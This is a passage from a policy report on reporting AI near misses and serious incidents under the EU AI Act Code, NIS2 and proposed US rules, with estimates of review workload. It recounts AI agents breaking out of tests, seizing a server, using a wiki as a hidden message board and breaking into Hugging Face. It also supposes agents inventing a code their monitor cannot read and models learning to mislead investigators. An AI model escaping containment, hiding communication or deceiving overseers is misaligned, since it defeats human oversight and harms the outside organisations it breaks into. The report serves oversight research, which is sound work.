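The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". It lists nine kinds of information that a company must give the AI Office about a serious incident. The ninth is any pattern from the company's monitoring that it can reasonably assume to be connected to the incident, "such as individual or aggregate data on near misses". The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). The template also has an item on near misses, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

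The AI Office will therefore normally receive near-miss data only as part of a report on a serious incident. It might then learn that the same failure had already nearly caused harm dozens of times. It could use this data to judge how common the failure is and whether it is becoming more frequent, much as England's national team searches low-harm reports after a patient has died. However, the data would arrive too late to help prevent the first serious incident.

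Even then, the near-miss data can take months to arrive. The first report needs only the first seven items, which include the harm done and the chain of events but not the root cause or the near misses. The company must send an update at least every four weeks with whatever else it has found. The complete report is due 60 days after the incident is "resolved", which means the company has adopted corrective measures. The Code sets no deadline for adopting them.

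The wording also leaves companies a lot of discretion. Near misses are only an example of a pattern, and the company judges which ones are connected to the incident. The patterns must also come from "post-market monitoring", which the Code defines as starting when a model goes on the market. OpenAI's clearest warnings before the Hugging Face breach came from training and testing. A company that read this item literally could leave out a message board that agents set up during training, although a full account of the chain of events ought to mention it.

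Information about near misses can also reach the AI Office through the framework that each company signing the Code must write to describe how it manages systemic risks. If near misses suggest that the risks from one of its models are unacceptable, the company must reassess the framework. If it then changes the framework, it must send the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it, with a note of what changed and why. This can happen before anyone is harmed, but only if the company decides both that the near misses suggest unacceptable risks and that its framework needs changing. Even then, the note might include very little about the events themselves.

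The Code's record-keeping rules may be more useful than either route. Samwald and colleagues recognise that information about the lead-up to an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of it. Companies that sign the Code therefore agree to record relevant information before a serious incident happens, and to keep their documentation for at least five years. This should reduce the number of cases where nobody can establish the facts because the logs no longer exist, a problem Paeth and colleagues found with public databases.

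This applies only to companies that sign the code. OpenAI signed it. Meta, whose model also entered another company's systems during a test, announced in 2025 that it would not sign. Meta must still report serious incidents under Article 55, but that article has no provision for near misses.

### How EU cybersecurity law treats near misses

The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law for sectors such as energy, transport, banking and health, has a near-miss channel alongside compulsory reporting. It defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised data or computer services but didn't, because someone prevented it or for some other reason. Even organisations that the directive doesn't otherwise cover can report near misses voluntarily to the national authorities.

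Organisations within the directive's scope must also report "significant incidents", with an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. An incident is significant if it has caused, or "is capable of causing", severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation or considerable damage to others. Compulsory reporting under NIS2 therefore takes account of potential severity, which the AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not.

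Suppose an intruder takes control of a power company's switching system, and engineers remove the intruder before any power is lost. The company would probably have to report this under NIS2, because the intruder could have caused a blackout. If a firewall had stopped the intruder from getting in, the event would be a near miss, which the company could report voluntarily. If the intruder were an AI agent, neither event would be a serious incident under the AI Act, because neither caused harm.

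Under NIS2, a voluntary report can't create extra obligations for the organisation that submits it. Every three months, national authorities send ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, anonymised summaries that include near misses, so one body can see near misses from across the EU. The AI Act has no equivalent. However, countries may deal with compulsory reports first under NIS2, so near-miss reports could be left unread, as most low-harm reports in England are.

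A voluntary channel may also get little use. Few English GP practices record incidents, and American pilots report them partly because a report can protect them from penalties. A company that reports a near miss under NIS2 gets only an assurance that reporting won't make its position worse.

NIS2 would need some changes to work well for agent breakouts. Like US data breach laws, it requires reports from the organisation whose systems are at risk, which may not notice the attack. A developer could use the voluntary channel to report that its agent had tried to attack someone, but the directive wasn't written for that case.

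The two laws also overlap. Latham & Watkins explain that, under the Commission's draft guidance, providers of high-risk AI in sectors with equivalent reporting rules, such as critical infrastructure under NIS2, would use Article 73 only to report breaches of fundamental rights. They would report all other incidents under their sector's rules. Providers could therefore report some AI failures in a power grid through a system that accepts near misses, but could not do so for similar failures elsewhere.

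### Whether OpenAI had to report the breach

It is unclear whether the Act required OpenAI to report that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. That depends on whether the breach did enough harm and whether the Act applies to tests.

Nobody was hurt and no critical infrastructure stopped working. The agents took internal data, credentials and private code, and OpenAI could have argued that this wasn't serious harm to property. But the Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which explicitly include cyberattacks. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July, so the deadline would have been 25 July.

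The Code also states that the Act's definitions override its own, and the Act's four outcomes don't include cyberattacks. On a strict reading, a cyberattack is a serious incident only if it leads to one of those outcomes, for example by exposing personal data in breach of data protection law. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

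One of OpenAI's earlier warnings was the agents' takeover of its server on 5 July. Under the Code's five-day deadline, a report on the takeover would have been due on 10 July, a day before the agents began breaking into Hugging Face. But the takeover had not yet harmed anyone outside OpenAI, so it was most likely a near miss, and OpenAI had no duty to file a report for a near miss alone.

The dispute over testing is harder to resolve. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the research model behind most of the attack was never meant for release, so the EU's rules may not cover it. The exemption sensibly spares a university from filing reports on a prototype that never leaves its lab,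 but OpenAI's agents did leave the lab.

There are good arguments for the opposite view. The test also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards, but the Code treats a version without safeguards as part of the same model. The Act also requires providers to assess systemic risks from developing these models as well as from selling them. Companies that sign the Code recognise that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release.

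These arguments make a reasonable case for a duty to report, particularly for a company that has signed the Code. They are weaker for a company that hasn't signed and whose agent escapes from a test of an unreleased model, although the escape could be just as dangerous.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach but not two other episodes, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In one of them, its agents used a German wiki as a message board. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, argues that this fell short of a serious incident.

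In the other episode, in May, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers made it public in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the episode and was in contact with OpenAI, but had not received a formal report.

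Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty fairly narrowly, since it reported only what appears to be the most serious of its known incidents. That interpretation may well be lawful. But if the researchers are right about RubyGems, that incident was a precursor to the Hugging Face breach about two months later, and the AI Office could have learned of it from OpenAI only if OpenAI had noticed it and chosen to report it.

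### The Commission's inquiries

Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began. In August, the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

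OpenAI and Anthropic had also given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but it judged these insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes requests to the leading developers about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of. A report on a single incident might not be enough to answer that, because it would cover only the environment that failed.

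The AI Office can use requests like these to ask for records of near misses, which fall below the severity threshold, before anyone has been harmed. But it has to know what to ask for and have enough staff to read the answers. The unit with the new powers had 36 people when those powers took effect, according to The Next Web. It also has to evaluate models and check that general-purpose model providers meet all their other duties.

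By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg's sources, that it was preparing investigations that could begin that month or slip to January. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. If it finds that a company broke the Act's rules, it can fine the company up to 3% of annual sales.

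Lawyers have questioned whether the Commission can punish a company for what happened in a test. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could get around the research exemption by treating the breaches as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The Commission then wouldn't have to show that either breach was a serious incident, but this would leave open whether developers must report future breaches.

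A company might conclude from this case that reporting is risky, because OpenAI reported the breach and may now face an investigation. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that is much weaker protection than NASA offers pilots. Silence would hardly have helped OpenAI, since Hugging Face had already made the attack public and the Commission questioned dozens of companies anyway. A developer has much more to gain by keeping quiet about a near miss that it finds in its own logs and that no outsider knows about.

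## Proposals for reporting below the threshold, and the burden they bring

A developer that finds a near miss in its own logs rarely has to tell anyone. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, April 2026) found no binding AI rules that made near-miss reports compulsory. A September 2026 brief from the think tank GovAI, by Zaheed Kara, recommends extending compulsory reporting in US states and the EU to near misses, and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Under such rules, OpenAI would probably have had to report that its agents took over a server on 5 July 2026. GovAI also recommends independent investigations of the more serious incidents and near misses.

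Others would make near-miss reporting voluntary. The Future Society, a nonprofit, wants to require companies to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials, but only invite reports of near misses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Dixon and Frase (2024) propose mandatory reports, voluntary reports, and citizen reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. They argue that each kind leaves gaps on its own. In healthcare, for example, voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare.

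A voluntary channel also needs companies to join it. Wei and Heim describe how US railways copied aviation's confidential reporting system, with NASA again running it. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. AI developers may be just as reluctant, since they compete fiercely and already share little about their models. Wei and Heim leave the overall design open, but for severe incidents they suggest a short compulsory report soon after discovery, with details to follow. They see voluntary channels as a way to learn about near misses, preferably through an agency that can't punish anyone.

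### Deciding which events to report

A duty to report near misses also requires a definition of them. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, criticises the OECD for defining a serious hazard as an event that "could plausibly" lead to serious harm. Suppose a developer learns that someone will use its model to strengthen a cyberattack on a water treatment plant. If nobody on call understands water systems, the staff may not be able to tell whether serious harm is plausible.

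Ortega, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. One claim in it might be that the model can't help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure. After release, any event that weakens a claim in the case would be an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. The proposal therefore covers precursors to harm. If the model helps a non-expert attack an electricity substation, the claim is false even if no one loses power.

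The proposal's weakness is that the threshold depends on the developer's own claims. A developer that claims its agents can't break into outside systems would have to report a single break-in, while one that claims only an acceptable level of risk could argue that one break-in changes little. Ortega recognises that this encourages developers to make few claims, and suggests that the government review each case before release. The proposal also covers only publicly released models, which would have excluded the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, though Ortega says developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too.

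The AI Incident Reporting Act, a simpler proposal that Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026, would give developers seven days to report incidents to the Secretary of Commerce, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Commerce Department would pass the most serious incidents to congressional leaders within 48 hours. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026) lists events the bill could cover, including a model trying to evade control, gain unauthorised access or resist shutdown. Fines could reach $2 million.

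Under a seven-day deadline, OpenAI would have had to report the alert of 27 June by 4 July, a week before its agents began breaking into Hugging Face's servers. A report on the takeover of 5 July would have been due on 12 July, a day after the break-in began. But the Commerce Department would set the thresholds in consultation with developers, who could press for higher ones. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for compulsory national rules that include incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

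Gomez and colleagues designed a flowchart of eight questions to decide which incidents need an international response. It sorts each incident into "escalate", "alert" (share information or offer support) or "discard". Incidents involving help with making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, or loss of the developer's control go straight to "escalate", even if nobody has been harmed. This approach copies the World Health Organization's rule that countries must always report smallpox, even if there is only one case.

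They tried the flowchart on ten incidents. Five came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". One of the alerts was a near miss in which security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They obtained about 1.5 million access tokens that criminals could have used.

The flowchart discarded another potential near miss, an alleged ricin poisoning plot that the Indian authorities had stopped. Nobody had confirmed that AI helped the plotters. The first question is whether AI was a cause, and the near-miss question comes last, so the flowchart can discard a case while AI's role is still unknown. It also discarded a case in which OpenAI allegedly flagged a user's violent conversations but didn't alert the authorities before the user carried out a school shooting. The third discarded case concerned military targeting,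 which existing laws often exclude.

Two of the escalated cases, sexualised deepfakes and psychological harm to chatbot users, were also doubtful. They qualified only after the researchers had grouped many milder events together, and even then neither reached the required 4 out of 5 in any single category of harm on the quantified scale. The same team designed the flowchart, chose the incidents and judged the results, so the test can reveal gaps but can't measure how often the flowchart is wrong.

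| Proposal | Events included without actual harm | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Near misses, including in training, evaluation and internal use | Frontier developers | Authorities under state and EU rules | None in its main recommendations |
| Dixon and Frase | Those that regulators specify, plus voluntary and citizen reports | Companies, individuals and the public | An independent outside body | "Timely" for compulsory reports |
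| Wei and Heim | Near misses, mostly through voluntary channels | Companies, employees, users and others | Regulators for compulsory reports, preferably another agency for voluntary ones | Soon after discovery for severe incidents |
| Ortega | Any event that weakens a national security claim | Developers of released frontier models | A government agency | 24 hours |
| House bill | Listed types of dangerous behaviour and capability | Developers of models that the Commerce Department selects | Secretary of Commerce | 7 days |
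| Gomez and colleagues | Weapons help, stolen weights, loss of control and revealing near misses | Mainly developers | Governments that coordinate a response | None |

### How many events would software find?

The most common objection to these proposals is that they would generate too many reports. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements would be cumbersome and lead companies to collect unnecessary information. AI makes the problem worse because software can search an agent's logs for every action that looks suspicious, whereas a nurse has to notice an error and find time to fill in a form.

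Suppose a developer's agents take 100 million actions a day in testing and internal use, and software flags one in 10,000. That makes 10,000 flags a day, or 3.65 million a year, which is more than the number of incidents the NHS in England records. Suppose also that 95% are false alarms and a person needs ten minutes to review each flag. If reviewers work seven hours a day, the developer needs 238 of them on duty every day to find 500 real events.

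Most of those flags will repeat one another, because agents often try the same thing many times. If software can sort them into groups of 20 with the same apparent cause, people can review one flag from each group. Gomez and colleagues point out that EU rules for banks already require something similar for computer failures. The developer can then review only a sample of the groups. In the last row of the table, reviewers each day check the 50 groups that software ranks as most dangerous and a random tenth of the other 450.

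| What people review | Reviews a day | Hours a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag | 10,000 | 1,667 | 238 |
| One flag from each group | 500 | 83 | 12 |
| The top 50 groups and a tenth of the rest | 95 | 16 | 2.3 |

Sampling misses some events. If 5% of the groups are real, the developer has about 9,100 real groups a year. Suppose 1% of those, or 91, could have led to serious harm. If the software ranks 90% of these dangerous groups among its top 50, reviewers will find about 83 and miss 8. If reviewers instead picked 95 groups a day entirely at random, they would find only 17, because random sampling works well for estimating how common something is but poorly for finding rare events.

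The regulator's workload depends on how developers report. If ten such developers reported every real group separately, the regulator would receive about 91,000 reports a year. At two hours each, those reports would occupy more than 100 people. If the developers reported only the dangerous groups individually and sent quarterly totals for the rest, the regulator would receive about 830 reports and 40 summaries a year. One or two people could read those, allowing two days for each summary, but investigating even a few of the events would take many more people.

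Totals also suit harms that have no clear beginning. OpenAI has estimated that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Reporting each case would be pointless, so Gomez and colleagues suggest that developers monitor the rate and report any abnormal rise.

These results depend heavily on the grouping. If the average group had 2 flags instead of 20, the developer would need 119 reviewers before any sampling. Software could also put a dangerous event in a group of harmless ones, where nobody would look at it. But good grouping can reveal patterns as well as save time. At OpenAI, a system that grouped events by server might have connected the takeover of 5 July with the message board from May.

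AI can do much of the reviewing too. At ten minutes each, the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's search flagged in 2026 would have taken people about 1.5 million hours to review, a year's work for roughly 950 staff. Anthropic used Claude instead. This is the only practical way to search so many transcripts, but a model may share the blind spots of the model it is checking. Matias and Zhang also warn that reinforcement learning can give models an incentive to mislead investigators.

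Reviewing reports could be expensive for governments. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency CISA will need billions of dollars over ten years to administer and review mandatory cyber incident reports. But that scheme covers companies throughout critical infrastructure, whereas only a small number of companies develop frontier models.

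### Incidents that people notice first

Automated searches find only what someone has designed them to find. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers hundreds of thousands of incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People such as engineers and customers raised 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services, and automated monitors raised the rest. False alarms were also more common in generative AI services, at 11.0% compared with 3.8%.

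Part of the reason was that the services were new. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. The share of incidents that people report may well have fallen since. Most of the severe incidents were slow responses or failed deployments, which are weak evidence about agents breaking rules. But users often had to report bad answers from a model, because a monitor that checks whether a service is running doesn't check whether its answers are right. The 38.3% is also a share of known incidents, so it doesn't count any that both the monitors and the people missed.

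Developers therefore need reports from people as well as from software. The voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA asks developers to set up channels for outsiders to report control incidents to them. These channels matter because people tend to complain to the company they dealt with. Wei and Heim cite a European poll in which 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, and only 10% told a public authority. A government website for citizen reports would miss most of those complaints unless companies passed them on.

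Several reporting channels together can capture a large share of events. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that more than ten US aviation reporting systems together capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. An AI agent's mistake may be harder to detect, since it may leave nothing that an outsider can see, whereas a bird strike often leaves a dent.

### Vague terms, lawsuits and secrets

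Vague reporting rules give companies room to avoid them. In an example from Wei and Heim, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, didn't make clear which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over. Carmakers denied that defects existed, gave misleading answers and said the problems had nothing to do with safety. One of them later issued a voluntary recall for the same problems NHTSA had identified. Rules for reporting near misses in AI could be avoided in similar ways, because "near miss" is at least as vague as "safety defect".

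One remedy is to shorten the chain of events that staff have to imagine. The federal guidance does this by defining a near miss as an event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. Staff then judge only whether the agent nearly broke its operator's limits, not whether a disaster might have followed. People can still disagree about what was foreseeable, and the agencies leave severity scores for future work.

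A list of events that must be reported leaves less room for dispute. Ortega describes a nuclear operator that had to notify the regulator in 2024 because a secondary containment, a barrier that helps keep radioactive material in after a meltdown, had not worked for eight hours. There was no sign of a meltdown, and nobody had to estimate the chance of one.

Thierer also warns that reports could end up in court. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society argues that reporting reduces the legal risk, because a company that learned from incidents and made improvements can show that it acted reasonably. That is true of a company that fixed the problem, but if a company reported a problem and carried on without fixing it, the report may be the best evidence against the company.

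GovAI therefore recommends trying safe harbours, which protect companies from some of the legal consequences of reporting. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also proposes them, and adds a kind of bond for voluntary schemes, which developers would pay in advance and get back gradually as long as they took part in good faith. Protecting a whole company would go further than aviation's immunity for pilots. A cautious version might stop courts from using the report itself but let them use the company's logs and question its staff. This is easiest to try with near misses, because no victim would lose a claim.

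Reports could also leak. A detailed account of how an agent escaped could help an attacker and might reveal a developer's methods to competitors. But different readers need different details. The maker of a flawed program needs to know the exact flaw, while other developers mainly need to know what task the agent had and which safeguard failed. The public can learn that an agent escaped without getting the details needed to repeat it.

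Leading developers already have a private arrangement of this kind. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. It is unclear how much they use it. Anthropic checked its own tests only after OpenAI's public announcement, so it had probably not received a useful warning through the agreement.

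### Box-ticking and looking less

Thierer also warns that disclosure rules can fail to produce useful information. A company can fill in every box on a form without finding out why something went wrong. CSET's follow-up to the hybrid proposal lists what every mandatory report should contain, including the type of incident, the severity of the harm, technical data and the circumstances. Standard forms make reports easier to compare, but also easier to complete without thinking.

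The better approach is to follow up on reports after they are filed. GovAI would require developers to plan how to fix a failure, and would have someone check that they did. Dixon and Frase want an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. The agency Ortega proposes could go further and order every relevant developer to improve its safety procedures. All of this follow-up requires expert staff, so it will work only if few enough reports need it.

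More worryingly, a reporting duty could discourage companies from searching their logs, since they can only report what they find. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers are usually the only ones who can see a hazard early, and have the least incentive to report it. Matias and Zhang think New York's RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and recommend making reports less burdensome to file.

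Requiring companies to report how much they searched would also help. Suppose one developer searches 1% of its transcripts and finds 5 near misses, while another of the same size searches all of them and finds 400. If the first developer's sample was random, it probably had about 500 near misses, even though its count makes it look much safer. Regulators could also require a minimum amount of monitoring, as OpenAI has suggested to California.

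More reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, which GovAI calls for, would also help. If victims can tell whose agent attacked them, a developer that hasn't looked for incidents runs a greater risk that someone else will find one first.

### Four cutoffs on the same events

The EU AI Act bases its reporting threshold on actual harm, the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive also considers potential severity, and the House bill lists types of event. A fourth option is to report all events in a regular summary.

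The table applies each cutoff to six kinds of hypothetical event at one developer over a year. "Harm done" covers events that caused death, serious injury or serious damage, and "potential severity" also covers events that could plausibly have caused them. The fixed list consists of unauthorised access to an outside system and loss of monitoring for more than an hour. The quarterly summary gives the number of events of each type that the developer noticed.

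| Event | Times a year | Harm done | Potential severity | Fixed list | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent with permission to manage a shop's orders deletes them, and the shop goes bankrupt | 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Counted |
| An agent under test breaks into a hospital's booking system but changes nothing | 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Counted |
| A network filter stops an agent from leaving its test environment, with other safeguards still in place | 3,000 | No | No | No | Counted |
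| A mistake turns off monitoring for a day, and nothing goes wrong | 4 | No | Perhaps | Yes | Counted |
| A chatbot recommends ten times the right dose of a medicine, and a pharmacist notices | 40 | No | Yes | No | Counted |
| Two agents doing harmless work invent a code that their monitor can't read | 1 | No | Perhaps | No | Counted as "other" |
| **Individual reports** | | 1 | 43 to 48 | 6 | 0 |
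| **Hours of work** | | 25 | About 1,200 to 1,350 | 150 | 200 |

The hour estimates are based on an assumed 25 hours for each individual report and 50 for each quarterly summary, counting the developer's and regulator's time together. Judging potential severity adds three hours per event, with the blocked escape attempts judged as one group.

A cutoff based on actual harm takes by far the least time to apply, but the regulator would learn only about the bankrupt shop. A cutoff based on potential severity would add the hospital break-ins and the dosage errors, but would take about 50 times as long. Most of that time would go to reporting the 40 dosage errors separately. If the developer could judge and report them as one group, the total would fall to between 130 and 255 hours. But the developer would still have to decide whether a day without monitoring could have ended badly, and it might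 prefer to decide that it couldn't have.

The fixed list requires little judgement and catches both the break-ins and the monitoring failures. It misses the dosage errors because it was written with escaping agents in mind, much as the mine rules missed trucks. It also misses the bankrupt shop, because the agent had permission to use the system it damaged.

The summary includes everything the developer noticed, but in very little detail. The hospital break-ins would appear only as a count of 2, up to three months after they happened, and the agents' secret code as a count of 1 under "other". A regulator could combine the summary with the fixed list and a duty to report serious harm, which would take about 375 hours a year. It would then receive individual reports on the shop, the break-ins and the monitoring failures, but only a count of the 40 dosage errors. It would have to ask the developer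 what had nearly happened to those patients.
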